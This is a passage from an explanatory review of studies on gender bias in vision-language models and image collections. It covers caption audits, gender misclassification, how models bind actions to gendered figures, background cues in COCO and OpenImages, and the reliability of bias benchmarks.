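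The study measures whether captions assign a gender and does not compare looks with jobs, but its figures show how an audit could go wrong. Copilot left out the gender of 16 of the 25 women but only nine of the 25 men, and it called three men women. An audit based on its captions would count 12 women and 13 men, close to the even split in the photographs. But the group of 12 women would include three men and leave out most of the women photographed, and any comparison of how women and men are portrayed would use those groups.

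### VisBias

In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared how models behave when asked to judge a person with how they behave when helping with another task. They call bias in the first case explicit and bias in the second implicit. These terms come from psychology, where the difference is whether people are aware of their bias. Here both terms describe the model's behaviour, not the content of the picture.

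| Task | What the model does | What counts as bias |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (explicit) | Picks the income, education, politics or religion of a person in a photograph | Answers differ between groups |
| Comparison (explicit) | Answers whether one person earns more or is more educated than another | Answers conflict when the researchers reverse the question and the order of the images |
| Description (implicit) | Describes a photograph | Some words are more frequent for one group |
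| Form completion (implicit) | Fills in the gaps in a picture of a personal information form | One answer strongly changes the likely answer to another |

The 700 photographs came from Google Images and were divided evenly among two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations, including doctor, nurse and firefighter. For the description task, each model described every photograph 16 times.

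GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused at least 98.8% of the time when asked to choose a person's income or religion. They answered the comparison questions, and GPT-4o gave no contradictory answers. LLaVA, an open model, gave contradictory answers on 21.4% of the pairs about education.

The descriptions differed more visibly by gender. GPT-4o used "hair", "styled" and "blouse" significantly more often for women, and "tie", "suit" and "beard" for men. Both lists describe appearance, but some job titles also differed by gender. "Doctor" was distinctive of men in the descriptions by Gemini and LLaVA, and "nurses" was distinctive of women in LLaVA's. The mix of occupations can't explain this, because the collection had as many female doctors as male ones. Differences in clothing and setting might, because Huang and colleagues deliberately didn't control for them and, unlike Schwemmer's team,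 had no hand count of what each photograph contained.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models show modest bias in the explicit tasks and stronger bias in the implicit ones. This gap is hard to measure because each task has its own measure, and the form contains no photograph of a person. The study also treats refusals as unbiased, which favours the most cautious models on explicit questions. A contradiction between two answers could also mean that the model confused the order of the images. It is safer to conclude only that a model can refuse to guess a woman's income and still describe her differently from a man.

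### Newer models

Refusals have made direct questions less useful for testing newer models. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried 300 prompts from each of four earlier benchmarks. GPT-5 declined to answer, or gave an unusable answer such as "Unsure", on 49% to 97% of them, depending on the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 81% to 100%. Asking for a caption avoids refusals, but the result also depends on spurious features, such as kitchen utensils that appear more often in photographs of women.

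They instead presented the photograph as a picture of the user and asked the model for a short story about an imaginary person. The user's gender should make no difference to the character's job, education or personality. The researchers scored each attribute from 0, if it appeared equally often for female and male users, to 100, if it appeared for only one gender. GPT-5 averaged 14.5, GPT-4o 26.3 and the open model InternVL3.5-14B 48.0. A score of 14.5 corresponds to a split of about 57 to 43. Some of that imbalance may be chance, because a job that appears in only a few stories will rarely split evenly.

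Every model tested showed some difference between male and female users. Male users more often got stories about mechanics, and female users more often got stories about nurses. This suggests that the associations remain in models that refuse direct questions, but it doesn't show how those models would caption a photograph.

### What this means for an audit

If a describer never mentions things that aren't there, the difference an auditor finds has two parts:

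ratio of mentions = ratio of occurrence × ratio of reporting

In the Congress portraits, the service mentioned smiles at least 3.6 times as often for women as for men (90/25). By the hand count, women smiled only about 1.06 times as often as men (91/86). The service was therefore at least 3.4 times as likely to report a woman's smile as a man's, so it created almost all of the apparent difference.

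The error can also hide a real difference. Suppose that women in a set of advertisements smile twice as often as men, but the captions are half as likely to mention a woman's smile as a man's. The captions then mention smiling equally often for women and men, so the advertisements look equal. Differences in staging are especially easy to miss this way. If a man stands and explains a chart to a seated woman, the caption "two colleagues discuss a chart" is true, but a text-based check can't detect from it who is standing or who is explaining.

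*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) matches each caption against lists of masculine and feminine words and treats a caption with neither as gender-neutral. This is a reasonable way to test whether a caption assigns a gender, but it can't detect when a caption describes a woman's hair and leaves out her job.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examined model-generated captions for web images and found crime-related words nearly three times as often for men as for women. That ratio alone can't show how much of the difference came from the photographs and how much from the captioning model.

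The choice of model also affects what the captions describe. In an analysis of sample captions, *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that Gemini almost always opens with the camera angle, while Claude tends to add what might be happening. An auditor interested in camera angles would get far more material from Gemini. If the auditor used one model for the women's pictures and another for the men's, differences between the models would look like gender differences in the pictures.

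*Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI-generated pictures, reduces some of these problems. It instructed Gemini 3.5 Flash to call everyone "the person" and not to mention gender, age or attractiveness. It used Gemini's open descriptions only to collect a list of features. Gemini then answered a yes/no question about every feature for every image, so it could not leave out a man's smile as it might in an open description.

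They also put the same kind of closed questions to a second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for 800 of the images. The two models agreed closely on whether the person was looking at the camera (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92) and less closely on whether the person was performing a task (0.65). Every main gender difference went in the same direction with both models, but the sizes sometimes differed a lot. For example, women were 19 percentage points less likely than men to be performing a task according to Claude, and six points less likely according to Gemini.

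Telling a model not to mention gender doesn't stop it from using gender, because the person is still visible in the picture. Two models trained on similar web images may also share a bias, which would make their agreement misleading. A hand count on a small sample of women and men, like the one Schwemmer and colleagues made for hair, is a more independent check.

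## Deciding who is a woman and who is acting

Comparing how pictures portray women and men requires first deciding which figures are women and who is performing the action. A mistake in either decision assigns a correct observation to the wrong group. If a program misclassifies a masked female surgeon as a man, it counts the scalpel in her hand as evidence that the pictures show men at work.

### Faces in children's books

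A team at the University of Chicago counted women and men in 1,130 children's books published between 1923 and 2019, all recognized by American book awards. More than 80% of the pictures are drawings, but the best face detectors had been trained on photographs. *Measuring Representation of Race, Gender, and Age in Children’s Books*, by Szasz, Harrison and colleagues, describes how the team built and tested its own tools.

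The researchers first marked 5,403 faces by hand on 1,963 pages, including the faces of some animals with human features. They then used these faces to train a detector with AutoML Vision, a Google service that builds image models from labelled examples. In tests, 93.4% of the items it identified as faces were faces, and it found 76.8% of the faces present. In books recognised by the two oldest awards, the Newbery and the Caldecott, it detected 22,198 faces, while Google's standard detector detected 2,957.

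Assigning a gender was harder. Three research assistants each labelled 980 faces from the books as female, male or unsure, and the most common answer became the label, which was "unsure" for 134 faces. Agreement on gender was 0.75 on Fleiss' kappa, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two coders. The team compared three classifiers with the human labels on 280 of the faces.

| What the classifier learned from | Accuracy on faces from the books |
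|---|---|
| 700 labelled faces from the books | 53.6% |
| UTKFace, a set of photographs | 65.2% |
| FairFace, a larger set of photographs | 66.8% |

These are poor results, since always answering "male" would have been right for 46% of the 980 faces. The FairFace classifier is about 94% accurate on photographs. Part of the drop may come from the "unsure" faces, because the two classifiers trained on photographs could only answer "female" or "male".

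For the full analysis, the Chicago team used a classifier trained on UTKFace. It labelled 39% to 51% of faces in the Newbery and Caldecott books female, depending on the decade. The team also counted pronouns, first names, famous people and words such as "queen" in the text. Women's share of these was 34% to 45% in every collection except the books that won awards for highlighting girls and women. A summary from the university's Becker Friedman Institute describes this as women being seen more than heard, and suggests that some pictures include women symbolically without giving them a real part in the story.

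Classification errors could explain some of the gap. If 35% of both the gendered words and the faces were female, and the classifier correctly labelled 75% of the faces of each gender, it would label 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 0.25 = 42.5% of the faces female. Gendered words are much easier to classify than drawn faces, so errors would mainly move the figure for pictures towards 50%.

The books about girls and women seem to be better evidence that the gap is real. The classifier labelled 71% of their faces female, while 56% of their gendered words were female, and errors of this kind would have lowered the 71%. But the institute's summary describes an earlier version of the study that used a classifier trained on faces from the books, and in that version this collection was the one exception to the pattern. This part of the finding may therefore depend on the choice of classifier.

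A face detector also can't count a character drawn from behind. When preparing the training pictures, the team left out indistinct faces and some head positions because it thought a program shouldn't have to find a face that a person can't easily see. But a child may still know from the story that the figure at the sink is the mother. If illustrators draw one gender from behind more often than the other, the count will be biased, and a larger sample won't correct it.

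A classifier trained on photographs of people has no sound basis for deciding whether a drawn animal, such as a bear, is female, but it must still output a gender. The story may indicate the bear's gender with a pronoun, but a program that processes only the face can't use that information.

### Figures whose gender nobody can see

A vision-language model can use the whole scene, so it can give an answer about a person's gender even when no face is visible. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, examined how such models answer when the picture doesn't make gender clear. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to create over 800 pictures of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations. A person checked every picture and discarded any with visible signs of gender.

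The researchers tested four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When they asked what the person was doing, the two Qwen models and InternVL2.5 almost always avoided mentioning gender. LLaVA sometimes assigned a gender, usually male, and did so for 80% of the delivery drivers. The researchers then asked each model to guess in one word whether the person was male or female. The table covers nine of the occupations.

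| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL: male | Qwen2.5-VL: male | LLaVA: male | InternVL2.5: male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
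| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

Makeup artists were the only occupation that all four models labeled mostly female, and no model did so for any occupation with a male-majority workforce. When the researchers prompted Qwen2-VL to list its reasons before guessing, in one case it listed that people typically associate flower shops with women and that a florist can be of any gender, then guessed male.

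Qwen2-VL labelled 37% of the pilots female but only 12% of the hairdressers, the reverse of what job stereotypes would predict, so the models were not simply repeating those stereotypes. Details of the pictures probably mattered too. Image generators also tend to draw men. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that they did so 68.3% of the time for professions with no gender stereotype, so a faceless figure could still have a slightly masculine build that one checker wouldn't notice.

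Marin-Llobet and colleagues repeated the test with real photographs of construction workers and nurses and got similar results. This makes the generated pictures a less likely cause of the effect, but the comparison covered only two of the 15 occupations, and its analysis of the model's internal layers used ten images per condition.

When an image doesn't show a figure's gender, neither "man" nor "woman" is a correct label. A program that must choose will label most figures in helmets, masks or heavy gear as men, and these are often the figures doing physical work. An audit can keep those guesses out of the comparison by allowing the answer "can't tell", an option the Chicago research assistants had.

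### What happens inside the models

A generative VLM passes the vector for each patch of a picture through a stack of layers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues measured whether these vectors were closer to female or male words on the way. At each layer, they:

1. projected each patch's vector into the space that the model uses for words;
2. found the 20 closest words in a balanced list of female words, such as "mother", and male words, such as "father";
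3. subtracted the number of male words from the number of female words and divided by 20;
4. averaged the scores of the 5% of patches with the strongest association in either direction.

A patch with 14 female and 6 male neighbours scores (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. Positive scores are female and negative scores are male. In support of the measure, pictures without people scored close to zero, and the signal almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the gender labels on the words.

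Firefighters and construction workers scored male from the early layers to the last. Nurses and makeup artists scored most strongly female about 70–80% of the way through the network, and still scored female at the end, though less strongly. Florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers also scored female in the middle layers, but their scores then fell sharply and in several cases became male. No occupation lost a male association this way. In LLaVA the effect was milder, and female scores faded towards zero without becoming male.

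Fading female associations can't explain every male answer. Cleaners scored male in the middle layers too, so there was no female association to fade.

The female score also fell in the late layers of a version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model how to respond to users. The fall was smaller there, so instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect without creating it. When the model received only the name of an occupation, with no picture, the female association of words such as "nurse" grew stronger in the late layers. The fall therefore seems specific to the processing of images.

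Clothing colour had a large effect. Giving construction workers a pink hat roughly halved their male score, although the score stayed on the male side. Nurses in pink scrubs had more than twice the female score of nurses in blue ones. These are internal scores from one layer of Qwen2-VL, so they don't show how often a pink hat would change the model's answer.

The researchers used two interventions to test whether the association in the middle layers affects the answer. They removed a gender-related component from the patch vectors at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, and the share of nurses the model labelled female fell from 65% to 30%. The share of firefighters labelled female stayed at zero. They then added a female component in the middle layers for three occupations that the model usually labelled male. The share of female answers rose from about 22% to 100%, while adding a random component of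 the same size changed almost nothing.

This is good evidence that the middle layers influence the answer, but weaker evidence that the late collapse produces the male default. The model generates its answer at a later position in the sequence, which draws on the patches layer by layer. Nothing uses the patch vectors from the final layer, so a collapse that happened only there could not affect the answer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also leave open which components cause the collapse.

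The layers where a model is most sensitive to gender are not necessarily the best places to correct its bias. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a photograph contained, for example, a female doctor. They then swapped the gender in the question and replaced the activity of one layer at a time. The layers that process language generally had the largest effect on the answer, but the pattern varied between model families. In a follow-up test on six layers of one LLaVA model, the size of a layer's effect correlated only weakly (0.33) with how much intervening there reduced bias.

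### Two people and one action

A program may recognise a woman and a man in the same picture but confuse what each is doing. *VISOGENDER* (Hall, Gonçalves Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 690 photographs covering 23 occupations. In the two-person photographs, a model had to choose between captions such as "the doctor and her patient" and "the doctor and his patient". The table gives average accuracy for the contrastive encoder CLIP and two captioning models.

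| Model | One person | Two people of the same perceived gender | Two people of different perceived gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92% | 79% | 36% |
| BLIP-2 | 92% | 93% | 60% |
| GIT | 96% | 97% | 48% |

If the doctor and the patient are both women, a model can choose "her" without identifying which one is the doctor. It has to match gender to role only when one is a man and the other a woman, and a random guess would then be right half the time.

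CLIP did worse than guessing. Its average accuracy and the gap between its results for women and men imply that it was right for about 54% of the female professionals in mixed pairs and 19% of the male ones. With a male professional and a female client, it therefore chose "her" about four times in five, as if it were responding to the presence of a woman anywhere in the picture. Stereotypes about jobs don't explain this result, but they fit BLIP-2's better, since its advantage for men over women tended to be larger in occupations with fewer women in the US workforce.

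*GABInsight* (Abdollahi, Ghaznavi and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of expectations more clearly. It tests for what it calls gender-activity binding bias, a tendency to attribute an activity to the person whose gender fits the stereotype, using about 5,500 pictures generated with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. For each activity, the pictures show a person of the expected or the unexpected gender performing it, either alone or with someone of the other gender present.

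Twelve models, including CLIP, had to choose between two captions that differed only in who was acting. With one person in the picture, they were right about 80% of the time, whichever gender was acting. But when the person of the unexpected gender was acting, adding someone of the expected gender reduced accuracy by about 33.2%. Some of that drop occurred because two-person scenes are harder. Comparing only two-person scenes is fairer, and there accuracy was 13.2% lower when the unexpected gender was acting. Average accuracy in these scenes was above 60% when the expected gender was acting and below 50% when the unexpected gender was, so in counter-stereotypical two-person scenes the models chose the reversed caption more often than the true one.

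The wording of the captions may be partly responsible. Even without a picture, most of the models placed the sentence about "a person" doing something closer to the version with the expected gender for most of the activities. Abdollahi and colleagues also reversed the task, giving the models one caption and two pictures. Accuracy was then about 50%, which suggests that the models could hardly detect who was acting and that, in the original task, they often defaulted to the more familiar caption.

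### Newer models

On the pronoun test, error rates for women and men are more even in some newer open models, but not in all of them. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* reports results for six of these models on VisoGender's two-person photographs. Qwen3-VL's error rate was 3.6 percentage points higher for male professionals, and InternVL3.5's was 3.4 points higher for female professionals. The gap was far larger for MiniCPM-o 2.6, whose error rate was 45 points higher for women, and for Phi-3.5, whose error rate was 36 points higher for men.

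All six models had gaps below two points when they captioned photographs of one person, so a good result on single portraits is weak evidence of how a model handles scenes with two people. A small gap doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can be wrong equally often about women and men. The two-person results combine same-gender and mixed pairs, so they don't show how often the newer models swap roles.

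Examples in the prompt can change whether a model makes more errors on women or men. On photographs of one person, MiniCPM's error rate was 27.5 points higher for women. With eight examples showing only women in the prompt, it was 27.2 points higher for men. An auditor who illustrates a codebook with a few sample pictures could therefore shift the results without meaning to.

*From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), a benchmark about social relationships, found that larger and stronger models did not consistently have smaller gender gaps. The gaps did not all follow the traditional pattern, since female characters more often got the higher status and the main role.

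### A woman repairs a car while a man watches

A contrastive encoder of the kind in *GABInsight* might compare a photograph with its correct caption, "a woman is repairing a car and a man is in the scene", and with the same caption with the genders reversed. If the similarity score is 0.28 for the correct caption and 0.29 for the reversed one, the program chooses the reversed caption and records the wrong roles.

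| Figure | In the photograph | In the program's record |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | Repairs the car | Is present |
| Man | Watches | Repairs the car |

The headcount is still correct, with one woman and one man, so checking who is present would not reveal the mistake. But the record of how they are portrayed is reversed. A picture that contradicts a stereotype now counts as an example of it, and a detector based on Goffman's function ranking might flag the photograph as biased.

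Across a collection, errors like this can create a bias or hide one. In a collection of 200 photographs of a woman and a man with a car, each might do the repair in 100. A program might correctly identify who is doing the repair in 62% of the pictures of men repairing and 49% of the pictures of women repairing, which is roughly in line with the results of Abdollahi and colleagues. It would then count 113 repairs by men, 62 correctly and 51 by mistake, so a balanced collection would appear to favour men.

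If men did 180 of the 200 repairs, the same program would attribute only about 122 to them, so their share would appear to be 61% instead of 90%. At this level of accuracy, the result depends more on the program's errors than on the photographs, and a very unequal collection would look only moderately unequal.

Asking about the action without mentioning gender can reduce the problem. The program could draw a box around each person, check whether that person is holding a tool, and record perceived gender in a separate step. This removes the stereotyped wording from the captions, but the person's gender is still visible in the image.

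### Assigning gender from appearance

Hall and colleagues labelled perceived gender from features such as faces, hair and clothing. This is reasonable for studying portrayal, since viewers also react to what they see. But viewers don't always perceive the same gender, as the Chicago labels show, and the two available labels don't cover people who present as neither a woman nor a man. The researchers acknowledge that their labels may misgender people, and they let anyone pictured ask for a correction or removal.

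Balancing a test set by perceived gender can also narrow what it covers. Hall and colleagues kept only occupations for which they could find five suitable photographs of every gender combination. They dropped plumbers, for example, because they could not find five of a female plumber with a male client. The test set is therefore most likely to miss the counter-stereotypical scenes that are rarest online, which may also be the hardest for models.

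They also recognise that a model must identify gender well to score well on their test, and they condemn using that ability for surveillance.

A further problem arises when the features used to decide someone's gender are also part of the portrayal. If 40 of 50 women and five of 50 men have long hair, a program that relies on hair alone will record 45 women, all with long hair, and 55 men, all with short hair. The real rates of long hair, 80% for women and 10% for men, become 100% and 0% because the program has counted the ten short-haired women as men and the five long-haired men as women. Clothing colour could have the same effect if a program treats pink as a sign that someone is a woman.

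## Scene composition as a gender cue in photograph collections

A program can often guess the perceived gender of someone in a photograph even after a researcher has hidden the person. In large collections, pictures of women and men differ in their backgrounds, objects, poses and even average colour. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, call these cues gender artifacts. They define an artifact as a cue, such as colour or shape, that correlates with gender labels, that an image classifier can learn and that people can interpret. They chose the word because the correlation may come from how someone put the collection together rather than from how the people in it present themselves.

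### Taking the pictures apart

The researchers used COCO and OpenImages, two large photograph collections that developers often use to train and test object recognition. Men account for 69.2% of the gender labels in COCO and 62.9% in OpenImages.

For each test, the team altered all the pictures in the same way, for example by blacking out the background. They then trained a new classifier to predict "female" or "male" from some of the altered pictures and tested it on others. If it did better than chance, whatever was left in the pictures still carried information about gender.

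They scored the classifiers by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen picture labelled female as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen picture labelled male. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. A program that always answered "male" would label 69.2% of the COCO pictures correctly, but its AUC would be 50%.

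| What the classifier received | AUC, COCO | AUC, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% | 81.2% |
| Person on a black background | 92.7% | – |
| Background, with the person's exact shape blanked out | 79.6% | – |
| List of the objects present | 75.4% | 63.3% |
| White silhouette of the person on black | 74.8% | – |
| Background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% | 63.1% |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% | – |
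| Picture reduced to 7 × 7 pixels | 59.2% | 63.9% |
| White rectangle showing the person's size and position | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| The 17 body points, centred and scaled to one size | 58.0% | – |
| Average red, green and blue of the whole picture | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| Position of the person's centre | 51.5% | – |

When COCO images were reduced to 28 × 28 pixels, a gender classifier scored 61.9% in colour but only 51.9% in greyscale, so it was relying on colour rather than shape. Meister and colleagues think this is because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up and generally have lighter skin.

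Distance and pose fit the same explanation. In COCO, people labelled female filled 18% of the picture on average, compared with 13% for people labelled male. The poses that the classifier rated most male showed small, active figures, such as people jumping or playing a sport, while those it rated most female showed larger, still figures. The person's position in the frame hardly helped to predict the gender label.

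The scores can't be added up, because the cues overlap. A baseball bat, a running pose and a green background often appear in the same photograph. The 79.6% score for the background also overstates what the background contributes, since a hole in the shape of the person can still show long hair or a skirt. Covering the person with a rectangle is a better test, although the rectangle's size and position also reveal something about gender.

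Some of the correlation may come from the labels, which the researchers took from COCO's human-written captions. If a caption writer couldn't make out a distant snowboarder and guessed "man" from the snowboard, that guess would be part of the reason snowboards predict "male". Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that models make similar guesses about faceless figures. A quirk of COCO's captions is unlikely to explain all the cues, because they carry over between collections. A classifier trained on COCO backgrounds scored 60.7% on OpenImages, compared with 63.3% for one trained on OpenImages itself. But the people who labelled OpenImages could also have guessed gender from context.

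### Why removing the cues doesn't work

Some developers have tried to prevent gender bias by hiding gender from the model, an approach known as fairness through blindness. They may cover the person or train a second network to erase any pixels that reveal gender. Meister and colleagues argue that this is largely futile. In COCO, a classifier can still predict gender with an AUC of 70.8% when a rectangle covers the person.

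Removing objects doesn't solve the problem either. COCO's annotations cover 80 types of object, and a gender classifier given only the presence or absence of the 14 most gendered types scored 72.1%. With 30 types chosen at random it scored 66.8%, and with ten it still scored 58.0%. Each removal also makes the images less useful, because a program meant to recognise skateboards can't do so once they have been erased.

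The team also examined an existing method that learns which pixels to erase. Of the pixels it erased, 76.8% were in the background. But people fill less than a fifth of a typical COCO picture, so the method was probably still more likely to erase a pixel showing a person than one showing the background. Even so, it erased about a fifth of the background, and the erased part may contain the objects that the program needs to recognise.

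Meister and colleagues recommend keeping the gender information and dealing with it openly, for example by reporting a model's errors separately for women and men or by training a separate classifier for each. They also recommend that the people who build collections decide which cues are acceptable for a given use. Their experiments show convincingly that common ways of hiding gender leave cues behind. The experiments can't show that every method would fail, and another model doesn't necessarily use a cue that a purpose-built classifier can find.

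### From a cue to a demeaning portrayal

None of these scores shows that a photograph demeans anyone, and Meister and colleagues explicitly say they don't claim this. Men may stand farther from the camera in COCO because more of them are playing sport and the photographer has to stay off the pitch. In that case, camera distance is a by-product of who gets photographed playing sport, which is the difference worth investigating.

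It isn't clear which gender the distance would disadvantage. *Facial Prominence of Political Candidates*, a study of Facebook profiles, cites evidence that viewers associate a prominent face with competence and ambition. Women fill more of the frame in COCO, but the size of the whole person isn't a measure of face-ism, so this result neither supports nor contradicts it. *Face-ism and Objectification in Mainstream and LGBT Magazines* cites an argument that emphasising the body is inherently objectifying. Applying that argument mechanically would mean classifying a footballer photographed from the stands as more objectified than a woman in a close-up portrait.

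To show that camera distance diminishes women or men, a researcher would first need to compare similar situations, such as women and men playing tennis at the same tournament. If a difference remained, the researcher would then need to test viewers' reactions to photographs that differed only in framing. *What's in a picture?* describes such an experiment with 171 West Germans aged 14 to 17. They saw either portraits or full-body photographs of the same people, printed from the same negatives so that expression and lighting did not differ, and rated everyone as more competent in the portraits. This shows that framing can change how competent a person seems, but the experiment tested only teenagers, and COCO's photographs differ in many ways besides framing.

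It also matters whether people recognise a correlation as a stereotype. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked 80 American participants whether Americans stereotypically associate COCO's objects with women, men or neither. A majority of those asked about an object reported a stereotype for only 13 of the 80 objects. Nobody reported one for 18 objects, including keyboards, which earlier researchers had treated as stereotypically male. In a second survey, the figure for OpenImages was 249 of 600 objects.

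The table compares these answers with some of the objects that helped Meister's classifier most.

| Object | Gender it predicted in COCO | Participants who called it a stereotype of that gender |
|---|---|---|
| Handbag | Female | 21 of 23 |
| Hair dryer | Female | 17 of 20 |
| Teddy bear | Female | 4 of 20 |
| Tie | Male | 11 of 14 |
| Snowboard | Male | 6 of 18 |

Teddy bears and snowboards are among the strongest statistical cues, but most participants didn't consider them stereotypes. The numbers for each object are small, so they are only a rough guide.

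Wang and colleagues then tested whether stereotypes in image search cause harm. They showed 600 people a page of search results containing mistakes, such as pictures of women without an oven in a search for ovens. Seeing this mistake made no significant difference to people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour compared with seeing the same mistake with pictures of men, or a neutral mistake involving bowls. One short exposure is a weak test, and the researchers think such effects probably build up over years.

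People did report finding the mistakes unpleasant. In a separate study of 100 people, women rated mistakes that reinforced a stereotype about one point more harmful than neutral ones on a 0-to-9 scale. Men's ratings showed no clear difference. In a larger study, men were more upset by some mistakes that violated a stereotype, such as a program wrongly detecting lipstick on a man. Wang and colleagues suggest this may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and that developers shouldn't give such reactions the same weight. Researchers therefore can't determine which portrayals are demeaning by surveying who feels harmed without also judging the reasons.

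### How the background gets into a bias score

The same cues cause a different problem when researchers use photographs to test a model. A common method is to ask a VLM the same question about many women and many men and compare the answers. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, use a causal diagram to explain what can go wrong. In the diagram, gender affects the model's output both directly and through the background, because women and men appear in different settings. A bias score measures both effects together.

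Suppose a model is asked whether each person pictured would make a good athlete. It answers "yes" for 80% of people on a sports field and 20% of people elsewhere, regardless of gender. If 70 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are on a field, the model will answer "yes" for 62 men (56 + 6) and 38 women (24 + 14). This gap of 24 percentage points in favour of men is due entirely to the setting. If the model were also ten points less likely to answer "yes" for a man in either setting, the overall gap would still be 14 points in favour of men, even though women would have the higher rate of "yes" answers in each setting.

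Whether the 24 points count as an error depends on the purpose. They are a misleading measure of how the model responds to gender, but an accurate forecast of what would happen if a company ran the model on similar photographs. For someone studying the collection itself, the main finding may be that men are on the field and women are not, since the setting can be part of how the pictures portray gender even if it is a spurious feature in a test of the model.

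### Four benchmarks and four alterations

Hirota and colleagues tested four benchmarks of real photographs with gender labels, excluding pictures with more than one person. They first repeated a version of Meister's test with equal numbers of women and men, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows how accurately a classifier predicted gender from each feature alone.

| Benchmark | Pictures | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
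|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender, from COCO | 4,724 | 56.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| FACET, from a large image-segmentation collection | 28,785 | 57.0% | 49.9% | 70.6% | 62.1% |
| MIAP, from OpenImages | 5,960 | 57.5% | 51.7% | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| PHASE, from Google's Conceptual Captions | 10,862 | 68.0% | 60.1% | 81.3% | 66.3% |

They then altered the photographs at three strengths by shifting the hue, changing the brightness, blacking out 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects, or blurring everything except the person. In a check on strongly altered photographs, people gave the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time, so the alterations barely changed the person's apparent gender.

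Generative models answered 81 questions about personality, skills and occupations, such as whether the person was selfish or would be better suited to being a teacher. The bias score was the percentage of "yes" answers for men minus the percentage for women. For CLIP and similar models, the researchers searched a gender-balanced set of images with phrases such as "a photo of a doctor" and measured how far the top 1,000 results were from an even split.

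Here are some of the results for generative models. A negative gap means more "yes" answers for women.

| Model and benchmark | Alteration | Gap before, in points | Gap after, in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3, COCO-gender | Weak blur | −0.92 | −2.53 | 175% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO-gender | Weak blur | −1.13 | −3.01 | 166% |
| InternVL-2.5, MIAP | 10% of objects masked | 0.83 | 0.42 | 49% |
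| Qwen2-VL, FACET | 10% of objects masked | 0.65 | 0.92 | 41% |
| EAGLE, MIAP | Strong hue shift | 0.75 | 0.59 | 21% |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO-gender | Strong lighting change | −3.69 | −3.62 | 2% |

Among the CLIP-type models, the largest shift from a weak alteration was 43%, again from blurring the background. In one search for "an unkind person", the top ten results before and after a weak blur shared only one photograph. Brightness, which predicted gender poorly in three of the four benchmarks, usually had little effect. Across all the tests, features that predicted gender better tended to shift the scores more, but the correlation was modest for generative models (0.31) and somewhat stronger for CLIP-type models (0.54).

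The percentages look dramatic partly because the original gaps were tiny. A change of 175%, for example, was only 1.6 points. The gaps may be so small because each one pools all the questions, so a bias toward answering "yes" for male mechanics could cancel out a bias toward answering "yes" for female nurses. Small gaps also make the rankings unreliable. Qwen2-VL went from the least biased of five models on FACET to the second most biased after the researchers masked objects, but only 0.07 points had originally separated it from the next two models.

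A larger difficulty is that blurring often widened the gap. If the background had caused the gap, blurring the background should have narrowed it. The backgrounds may have masked a larger difference in how the model treats women and men, or the model may react oddly to blurred pictures. The relative change doesn't include direction, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases. Hirota and colleagues have good evidence that the scores are unstable, but less evidence for their stronger conclusion that the scores reflect spurious features rather than gender bias.

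### Reporting sensitivity alongside bias

Hirota and colleagues don't think anyone can build a benchmark free of spurious features. Nobody can label and balance every property of a background, and generated pictures introduce new biases. They recommend publishing each bias score together with how much it changes on average when the pictures are altered.

In their example, a model with a gap of 0.05 that shifts by 10% is "more reliably unbiased" than one with a gap of 0.03 that shifts by 50%. This is debatable. If the second gap grew by half it would be 0.045, which is what the first would be after shrinking by a tenth. They also suggest a combined score:

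combined score = bias × (1 + α × relative change)

Here α sets how much instability counts. With α = 1, the first model scores 0.055 and the second 0.045, so the second looks better. The order matches their example only if α is greater than 2, and they don't recommend a value. Reporting the two numbers separately is more informative, ideally with the direction of each change.

### Benchmarks that work without the picture

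Some benchmarks fail for a simpler reason. In *Mapping Bias in Vision Language Models*, Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran several of them twice, once with the photographs and once with only the text. A benchmark that measures how a model responds to pictures should give clearly different results when the photographs are removed.

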